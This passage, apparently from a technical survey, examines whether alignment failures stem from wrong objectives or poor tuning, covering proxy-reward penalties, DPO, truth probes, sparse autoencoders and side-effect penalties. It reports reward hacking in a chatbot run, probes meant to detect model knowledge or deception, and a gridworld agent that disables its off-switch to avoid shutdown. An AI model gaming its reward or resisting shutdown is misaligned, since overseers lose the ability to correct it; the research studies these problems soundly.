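Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, brought this dispute to language models. They trained three small models on mathematics problems and rewarded accurate, short and clear answers. They compared seven existing ways of combining the rewards, including fixed weights and a Lagrangian method. All seven improved some goals but worsened others on some models. With fixed weights, for example, one model quickly became less accurate as it shifted to short answers that looked clear. Another model could improve on all three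 goals under the same training procedure.

Lu and Jiang explain this with a formula for a small training step. If s is the weighted sum of the rewards and η is the size of the step, the change in the average of reward m is approximately

$$\Delta \bar r_m\approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\eta\sum_j\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with a high total score also tend to do well on goal m. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.16 and a covariance of −0.09 with each of the other two rewards. With weights of one third each, its covariance with the total is (0.16 − 0.09 − 0.09)/3, or about −0.007, so training makes the model less accurate. With a weight of one half on accuracy and a quarter on each of the others, the covariance is 0.035 and accuracy improves. The other two goals also improve if each has a variance of 0.25 and they are uncorrelated with each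 other, because each then has a covariance of 0.0175 with the total.

In this example, the fall in accuracy is a tuning failure. Lu and Jiang's experiments might contain the same fault, because they gave the three goals equal weights at the start and didn't sweep the fixed weights. Their own method raises a goal's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. It balanced the goals better than the existing methods, and the weight on accuracy grew much faster than the others, so a larger fixed weight on accuracy might have been enough. The experiments show that equal weights can fail and that switching to a Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee success, but they don't show that no setting works.

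### Penalising where actions lead

Laidlaw and colleagues made a much stronger comparison, because they swept the coefficients of competing penalties and judged each penalty at its best. They started from their definition of a reasonable proxy reward. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, with averages m and m̃ and standard deviations σ and σ̃ under the base policy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

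$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]=r>0.$$

The proxy can be wrong by any amount outside the situations and actions that the base policy produces, so it makes sense to keep the trained agent close to what the base policy does. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation.

That comparison can miss a gradual drift. In the insulin simulation, the proxy overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision looks almost the same as the base policy, but after many decisions the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

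Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation s and takes each action a there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\frac{\sum_t \gamma^t\,P_t(s,a)}{\sum_t \gamma^t}$$

Here Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in situation s at step t and takes action a there. The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later moments less weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the frequencies add up to 1. A policy's average reward is then the sum of each reward multiplied by its frequency. To measure the distance between two policies' frequencies, they use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

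$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

This grows quickly when the agent often does things the base policy rarely does. KL divergence grows more slowly, which could matter if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, with rare but enormous overestimates.

Their main theorem uses this distance to limit how badly a proxy can mislead. Write G for the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ for the gain in proxy reward, each in units of its own standard deviation. If the agent does nothing that the base policy never does, then

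$$G\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains 0.4 standard deviations of proxy reward. If the χ² divergence is 0.25, the square root is 0.3 and the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the divergence is 1, the square root is 0.6 and the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound follows from measuring how much the proxy disagrees with the true reward under the base policy and limiting how much that disagreement can grow as the frequencies change.

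This suggests training the agent to maximise the expression in brackets. The base policy scores zero on it, so a perfect optimiser will find a policy that scores at least zero, and that policy can't be worse than the base policy on the true reward. It might not be any better, though. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which a better policy exists but no policy scores above zero on the expression.

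Nobody can compute the frequencies exactly in a large simulation, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate how unusual each situation and action is, and subtract the penalty from the reward. The agent then trains on the reduced reward, and the cycle repeats.

### Each penalty at its best

They tested the penalties in five environments. Three were the traffic, insulin and tomato simulations described earlier. In the fourth, an agent set lockdown rules during a pandemic, with a proxy that left out the political cost. In the fifth, a chatbot was trained on the scores of a small reward model, while a larger one stood in for the true reward. They tried a range of coefficients for each penalty, trained with five seeds at each value, and took the median true reward. The table shows the result at each penalty's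 best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | KL on actions | KL on situations and actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
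| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

(For the chatbot, the last two penalties are mathematically the same as penalties on actions alone, so the table repeats those results.)

In the insulin experiment, the usual KL penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy at any of 14 coefficients. The best penalty on situations and actions achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward did. Almost all of the difference came from penalizing situations as well as actions, since switching from KL to χ² added only 1.3.

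Comparing penalties at a single shared coefficient could have given the opposite result. With χ² and a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty on actions scored −74.8 and the penalty on situations and actions scored −113.3. At 0.01, the scores were −84.7 and −47.5. A defender of the losing penalty could blame tuning in either case, but that is much harder when every penalty had its own sweep. Choosing the best of several noisy results also favours whichever penalty had more tries, but here the KL penalty on actions had twice as many as the winner.

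A sweep can't cover every coefficient, so Laidlaw and colleagues add an impossibility theorem. It applies to penalties of any strength based on KL, χ² and many other ways of comparing action probabilities. For each such penalty, there is an environment with a correlated proxy in which some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their construction shows how the drift happens. An agent starts in a good situation and, at each step, may move permanently to a bad one that scores higher on the proxy. The base policy has a 1% chance of moving at each step, and the harmful policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between those choices is only about 0.004, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted time spent in the good situation falls by about a third.

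The theorem gives an environment for each penalty, but an empty working range would require a single environment in which every coefficient fails. For the ordinary KL penalty, calculus shows that one environment is enough. If the agent raises its chance of moving by a tiny amount, its gain in proxy reward is proportional to the change, while the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change. Whatever the coefficient, the gain from a small enough change therefore exceeds the penalty. In this environment, any change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward, so every coefficient leaves the agent at least slightly worse off than the base policy, though a very large coefficient makes the loss tiny. The same calculation applies to a KL penalty on situations and actions. The square root in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula avoids the problem because it keeps the penalty proportional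 to the change.

Together, the sweep and the theorem make a good case that penalising actions is the wrong approach in the insulin simulation. The penalty did badly across a wide range of coefficients, and the theorem explains why more tuning might not help. Neither proves that no coefficient would work there, because the theorem concerns an artificial environment and the sweep has gaps. The best coefficient for the χ² penalty on actions was the largest one tested, so the researchers should have tried larger ones. The best KL result was within a tenth of a standard deviation of the base policy, so it was not meaningfully worse.

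Imperfect optimisation also affected the results. In the tomato garden, the agent with the best penalty scored 9.17 on the true reward, while agents trained directly on the true reward scored only 8.54. Direct training therefore failed to fully optimise its objective, and the other runs may have fallen short of theirs too. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 25 in the insulin simulation, but training the KL runs for longer with other learning rates could test that.

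The best penalty tested can still perform poorly. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, scoring −10.24, but that is only about a fifth of the way from the base policy to the result of training on the true reward. This penalty has a working range if the standard is beating the base policy, but none of the tested penalties has one if the standard is getting halfway to the true-reward result.

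The results are not evidence against KL penalties on actions for ordinary chatbots, where each action is a whole answer and no later situation follows from it. The penalty improved the median score there, although one of the five seeds still ended in reward hacking at the best coefficient. By a separate measure, that model's answers beat the base policy's only 12% of the time, compared with a median of 51.5%. All five runs had the same objective and coefficient, so this setting would pass a standard based on the median but fail one based on the worst run. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to diverge when language models train over long conversations or use tools, since small changes in each action can then add up, as they did in the insulin experiment.

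## Whether the objective itself prefers the bad behaviour

A sweep shows what training produces at each coefficient, but when the result is bad, it doesn't show whether the optimiser missed a better solution or found what the formula rewards. The most direct test is to score both the bad solution and a known good one on the written objective. If the good one scores better, training failed to find it. If the bad one scores better, the objective is at fault at that coefficient, and the researcher has to repeat the comparison across the family.

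Repeating it is often cheap. Suppose the objective is task value T minus λ times measured harm H. The researcher measures T and H once for each solution, and the good one scores better whenever

$$\lambda\,(H_{\text{bad}}-H_{\text{good}})\;>\;T_{\text{bad}}-T_{\text{good}}$$

Checking the condition doesn't require a new training run. In the first example with three actions, the careful action had task value 8 and harm 1, and the destructive one had 10 and 4, so the careful action scores higher when 3λ > 2. With the faulty meter, the destructive action's harm reads 0.5, so the condition becomes −0.5λ > 2, which no positive λ satisfies.

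Sometimes a paper already reports the relevant figures. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato garden, agents trained on a penalised proxy scored higher on the true reward than agents trained directly on the true reward.

The objective may still be wrong even if the good solution scores higher than the bad one, because a third solution may score higher than both. When the designers wanted at most 5 units of harm, action A scored higher than action B at any λ above 1.2, but doing nothing then scored higher than A. The researcher therefore also has to train at a coefficient where the good solution scores higher than the bad one, preferably starting from the good solution. If the score improves while the behaviour gets worse, the objective is wrong. Similarly, a higher score for the bad solution doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, since some other good solution might score higher still.

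The two solutions can also tie on the objective, even at every coefficient. Which one training finds then depends on the optimiser, the starting point and luck, and even perfect optimisation can produce the bad behaviour.

The comparison is reliable only if both solutions are scored on the same data, with enough samples to average out the noise. A separate implementation of the formula guards against coding errors. The model must also be able to represent the good solution. If only a larger model can, the smaller model's failure to find it is little evidence of a problem with the optimiser.

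### When nobody has a good solution

A researcher without a good solution to compare against can usually start with the base policy, which is always available. A trained model that behaves worse than the base policy has failed by most standards. If it also scores worse on the written objective, training has worsened the score it was meant to improve.

In a simulator, researchers can often make a good solution by training on the true reward. For a language model, they can write good answers by hand and train on those. They can also shrink the problem until they can list every possible solution, which makes it less realistic but shows exactly what the formula rewards. Or they can plant an obviously wrong solution and check whether it scores as well as the right one.

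If all of this fails, researchers can still train with more seeds, more time and different optimisers. If these runs keep finding solutions that score better, the earlier runs were optimisation failures. Researchers have reason to suspect the objective if the better-scoring solutions also behave worse, though an undiscovered solution that behaves well might still score higher than all of them.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

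Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution for RLHF's best policy, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

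$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

RLHF usually assumes that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Substituting the expression for the reward makes the constant cancel and leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(l)}\right)\right]$$

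The average is over the comparisons in the dataset. Minimising this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the base policy.

DPO did well on academic benchmarks, and it is simpler and takes less compute than the older approach, which typically uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a fault in DPO's objective. They also found that poor settings had worsened PPO's results.

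Their argument against DPO uses a problem with three possible answers. The base policy gives the first two answers probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which somebody preferred the first answer to the second. If the trained policy gives these answers with probabilities a and b, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

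This reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, for any a above zero. The third answer doesn't appear in the formula.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Unrated answer | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nearly ideal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly unrated | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

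The last policy gives an unrated answer 90% of the time, yet it ties with the ideal policy at every β and beats the nearly ideal one. Under the original RLHF formula it would lose, because the KL penalty is infinite for a policy that gives an answer the base policy never gives. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy a perfect PPO run could find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO could never find some of the policies that minimise it.

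A defender of the objective can object that the bad policy is possible but training won't reach it. This is right in the simplest case, where the policy is a table with one adjustable score per answer. The DPO loss depends only on the scores of the two rated answers. Training therefore raises one score, lowers the other and leaves the third unchanged, so the unrated answer never becomes more likely.

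In a neural network, though, the answers' probabilities depend on shared parameters, so changing one can change the others. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, using comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer left out of the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some of the left-out answers, but the KL penalty kept their probability low.

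Tuning β can't break the tie, but better data can. If someone had also compared the third answer with the first and rejected the third, the bad policy would lose its perfect score. The group tested such improvements on a safety dataset with Llama-2-7B. Ordinary DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. First training the model to imitate the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%. Removing comparisons between two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%, and also removing comparisons between two safe answers raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. Having the model write new answers for a reward model to compare, over several rounds, raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% and was much more helpful.

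### An objective that ranks the worse policy higher

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) identifies a fault in DPO that persists even with unlimited data on every pair and a perfect optimiser. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities. A real model can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. DPO instead finds the closest fit to the true rewards that the model can express, and which fit is closest depends on how often people compared each pair.

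Their example again has three answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}\left(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\right)$$

At the start, θ is 0, each answer has probability 1/3, and the average reward is 1. A positive θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, best answer less likely, so the designers want θ to be negative.

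Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. People usually prefer the first, and DPO can match that preference only by making θ positive. If these are the only comparisons, the loss is lowest at θ = 1/β. At β = 10 the average reward falls to 0.97, and at β = 1 it falls to 0.85. With an accurate reward model, RLHF couldn't end below the starting reward, because the starting policy has no KL penalty and the best policy must score at least as well.

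The bad policy, with θ = 1/β, has a DPO loss of 0.58, while the policy with θ = −1/β, which favours the best answer, has a loss of 1.04. The fault is therefore in the objective, which gives the bad policy the lower loss.

Gopalan and colleagues assume a large β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point and makes their approximations accurate. Their general theory needs that assumption, but this example doesn't, because β and θ affect the loss only through their product. Changing β therefore changes the size of the best θ but never its sign. The average reward falls at every β, so if a working β has to beat the base policy, the working range is empty.

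The sign of the best θ depends on the mix of comparisons, however. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best θ is negative and the average reward rises. The best θ is positive only when comparisons between the first and third answers are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. How often a pair occurs acts like a coefficient, since it weights one term of the loss against another. A defender who is allowed to reweight the comparisons can find a setting that works, but changing β alone isn't enough. Someone who doesn't know the true rewards may have trouble telling which weights are right.

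Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each answer in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, so it no longer distorts the policy. The group trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on difficult exam questions. The original model got 25.4% right, DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. When the training and test questions came from the same collection, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. This fits the theory, but AuxDPO also has a coefficient of its own, so some of the gain could come from having one more thing to tune.

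### How better settings rescued PPO

Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary PPO could perform very badly. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with a reward of 10 for code that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved with five attempts as the researchers added one improvement after another.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
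|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| And larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| And a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO learns from each answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer did than expected. Advantage normalisation puts the advantages on a common scale and makes training more stable. Larger batches average over more answers before each step. These two changes leave the objective the same, and together they turned a large loss into a gain.

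Basic PPO looks like an optimisation failure by the score comparison too. The starting model solved about twice as many introductory problems as the PPO-trained model and had no KL penalty, so it probably scored better on the written objective. This evidence is not conclusive, because the objective rewards the average attempt on the training problems, while the table counts test problems solved in at least one of five attempts. A model that wrote less varied code could solve fewer problems in five attempts without its average attempt getting worse, but a fall from 38.6% to 18.0% is hard to explain that way.

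Unlike the other two repairs, the moving reference model changes the written objective, so it isn't just tuning. The reference for the KL penalty starts at the base policy and slowly follows the model as it trains, which lets the model move further from the base policy before the penalty stops it. This change accounts for the last 2.1 points on introductory problems.

With these improvements, PPO beat DPO on every task the group tried. On a harder set of programming problems, the starting model solved 15.2% and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO solved none after one pass through the data and produced a lot of meaningless code. Even a 100% failure rate doesn't show whether the objective or the optimiser caused the failure.

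The DPO loss could help show whether the objective favoured the bad behaviour. Before training, the policy equals the base policy, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every comparison and every β. If the model that wrote meaningless code had a loss below 0.69 on the training comparisons, it scored better on the objective than the working model it started from. If its loss was higher, training had failed to reduce the loss it was meant to minimise.

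Tuning has also narrowed gaps among variants of DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, were designed to learn good answers and preferences in a single stage and had no β. For each, the researchers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then trained it on the preference part of the loss alone. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, ORPO's win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ASFT rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%.

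They then added a β parameter to both methods. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate by a further 8.3 points on that kind of benchmark and by 43.4 points on a summarisation task. ORPO's win rate rose by 3.5 and 7.0 points. For the full comparison, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. Seven of the eight methods then won more than 90% of the time on summarisation. Many earlier claims that one method was better than another had depended on the set-up.

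DPO, ORPO and two other methods are pairwise, meaning that their losses depend on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The other four, including ASFT, are pointwise, and push the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods still did better on every measure after tuning. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the probability of such a clean split by chance is 1 in 70, or about 0.014. The average of each pairwise method's three best settings was also higher than that of any pointwise method, so the gap isn't due to a single lucky setting. The same division appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were mixed.

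Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity. Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss gives the model an incentive to raise or lower the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. This would matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, where capacity is useful but limited. Better settings removed most of the differences between the methods, and the one that remained seems to come from the form of the loss. The pointwise methods still improved greatly on the starting model, so this difference doesn't make them wrong objectives.

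### Looking for what a model believes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to detect whether a language model internally treats a statement as true, even if its output contradicts that statement. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It attracted alignment researchers because it learns without labelled answers, which people may be unable to supply once models can answer questions that humans can't.

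CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model reads both, and a small classifier called a probe converts the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into a probability that each text is true. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the two texts, the loss for one question is

$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\big[p_+-(1-p_-)\big]^2+\min\{p_+,\,p_-\}^2$$

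The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 for both has 1.45.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". But at least one other feature, falsehood, fits the loss equally well, because assigning 0.1 to a statement and 0.9 to its negation gives the same loss as assigning 0.9 and 0.1. In the original tests, they chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so they needed some labels at the end.

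Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much larger. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and write h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Consider the probe with

$$p_+=h,\qquad p_-=1-h.$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms vanish and the loss is the lowest possible. A probe for even numbers of letters scores exactly as well as a perfect probe for truth. Putting a coefficient on each term wouldn't help, since both terms are zero for both probes. A second theorem shows that any probe, however good its loss, has a counterpart with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way one likes. (It uses a slightly corrected loss that removes a bias towards low probabilities.)

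As with DPO, training won't necessarily find the wrong solution just because the objective scores it as well as the right one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may be unable to express an arbitrary property, and that training may not find the property even if the probe can express it. CCS uses a linear probe, which can't express many strange properties. So they added distractions to test what training would find.

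In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla was given film reviews, and 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, were supposed to learn whether each review was positive. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. These probes had to detect a combination of the added word and the pair's positive or negative label, as the theorem describes, because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word and a probe that detected only that word would give them the same probability.

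In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. In another version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt didn't include her answer to the question being tested. On questions about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. These probes remained accurate on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn. The researchers warn that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. In the film-review experiment, for example, a probe could succeed by checking whether two words in the prompt matched.

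They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and has no consistency requirement. The two methods made similar predictions, which suggests that CCS's successes come mostly from the contrast pairs and little from its loss. Almost any method will find truth if it is the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair, but CCS may find something else if that is more prominent.

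A defender might blame the data preparation rather than the loss. CCS already subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply learn which word came last. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends this by sorting the texts into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If the "Banana" texts form one cluster and the "Shed" texts another, this removes the difference between them before the probe is trained. This is a sensible repair for an unwanted feature that forms clear clusters, but it doesn't change the loss, so any features that remain still score equally well.

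Burns offered a different defence in 2022. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he expected few features to resemble truth closely, so researchers could list the candidates and work out which one represented the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. They expect future methods that add further consistency requirements to face the same difficulty.

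*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a later paper by Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues, does add a requirement. Its method has a language model label a set of examples and searches for the labels with the highest weighted sum of two scores. The first measures logical consistency, such as not marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. The second measures mutual predictability, the probability the model assigns to each label given all the others. Labels based on whether a question has an even number of letters might be perfectly consistent, but a model that doesn't detect letter counts would have trouble predicting them. The second score can therefore distinguish between sets of labels that CCS scores equally.

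Llama 3 models trained on the method's labels performed as well as models trained on the correct labels in three tasks, covering mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness, and better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues say the method's main limit is that it can find only concepts already salient to the model. If somebody prefers poems about the sun, for example, it does no better than chance at discovering that preference.

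That limit is close to the original criticism, because mutual predictability favours concepts that are natural to the model, and a popular misconception or a character's opinion can be natural too. The good results on common misconceptions suggest that correct labels often score higher in practice. A harder test would plant an opinion like Alice's in the examples and compare the score of the labels that follow it with the score of the correct labels. If Alice's labels scored higher at every weighting of the two terms, the new objective would have the same fault as the old one.

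### Two faults in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, another tool for looking inside language models, show that one method can have a wrong objective in one respect and bad settings in another. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, is active exactly when one recognisable concept is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and charges for using many latents. A simplified loss is

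$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,n$$

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstruction and n is the number of active latents.

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a fault they called *feature absorption*. A latent may seem to represent words that begin with S, yet fail to activate on "short" because a separate latent for that word has absorbed the information about its first letter. Anyone who used the first latent to detect words beginning with S would miss "short" without knowing it. A latent used to monitor for deception could miss cases in the same way.

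The formula shows why this happens. Suppose the direction u represents "begins with S" and v represents "is the word short". Most S-words have the activation u, and "short" has u + v. A faithful dictionary has one latent for u and one for v, while an absorbing dictionary has one for u and one for u + v. Both reconstruct "short" perfectly, but the faithful dictionary uses two active latents, with a penalty of 2λ, and the absorbing dictionary uses one, with a penalty of λ. The two dictionaries have the same penalty on every other S-word.

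The absorbing dictionary therefore scores better at every positive λ and ties at λ = 0, so tuning λ can't make the faithful dictionary score higher. Chanin and colleagues' experiments on hundreds of autoencoders also suggested that changing size or sparsity isn't enough to remove absorption.

*Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper on the same tool, traces another defect to a badly chosen sparsity level. An autoencoder that may use too few latents at a time blends concepts that often occur together. Suppose u and v are now perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for two concepts unrelated in meaning. One third of the activations are u, one third v and one third u + v, and the dictionary has only two latents.

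The faithful dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly with an average of 4/3 active latents, for a loss of 4λ/3. A blended dictionary keeps one latent for v and tilts the other from u towards v, so that the tilted latent can represent both u and u + v. It uses only one latent at a time, but even at the best angle its average error is 0.127, for a loss of 0.127 + λ.

| | Faithful dictionary | Rival dictionary | Lower loss |
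|---|---|---|---|
| "Short", λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | absorbing |
| "Short", λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | absorbing |
| Two concepts, λ = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | faithful |
| Two concepts, λ = 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | blended |

With two concepts, the faithful dictionary scores better on the objective whenever λ is between 0 and about 0.38, so blending at λ = 0.6 is a tuning failure. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that having too many active latents also mixes concepts, and that most autoencoders in common use have too few.

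Even this working range depends on the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary had a third latent, the autoencoder could use it for the combination u + v and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time. The loss would then be λ, compared with 4λ/3 for the faithful dictionary, which would again have the higher loss at every positive λ.

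## Whether a working setting can be found without measuring the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues chose their coefficient by scoring every run on the true reward, which a developer can't do without a way to measure the intended goal. The developer can't use their formula for the penalty's strength either, because it requires knowing the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

This problem is especially hard for side-effect penalties, because they are meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to list. A developer who could measure all the damage could subtract it from the reward directly.

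### Charging an agent for changes in its abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a penalty called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). They start from the observation that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that stays able to pursue many unrelated goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, once its designers have corrected its reward. AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and charges it whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

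$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would reduce their values to 4 and 8. The total change is 8 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.4λ. If pushing the crate saves time worth 0.1 and the longer route has no other disadvantage, the agent will push whenever λ is below 0.25.

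The formula also penalizes gains in ability. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on improves its ability to do almost anything.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In four of them the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it received a reward of 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers could measure what they cared about with a score that the agent never saw, which each side effect lowered by 2 points.

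They drew the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals contained no information about crates or people, and five were enough. A later paper by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single random goal in SafeLife, and the agents still completed their task while avoiding many side effects.

The discount factor γ mattered more. Low values produced a worse objective, because an agent's abilities then depend mostly on its immediate surroundings, so even walking incurred a large penalty. The best value in the crate gridworld was about 0.996. At values closer to 1, performance fell because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn, which made the objective harder to optimise.

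Side effects returned in the crate gridworld when λ was small, and the agent never reached a goal square in any gridworld when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent receives the full penalty of λ. Its net reward is then 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

### An off-switch that λ could not protect

The crate problem is a tuning failure, because the agent behaved well at a larger λ. The off-switch problem has another cause. In that gridworld, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and it can't reach the goal without disabling it. The designers want it to leave the switch alone. A simple version of AUP, which learned its values by trial and error and looked only one step ahead, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

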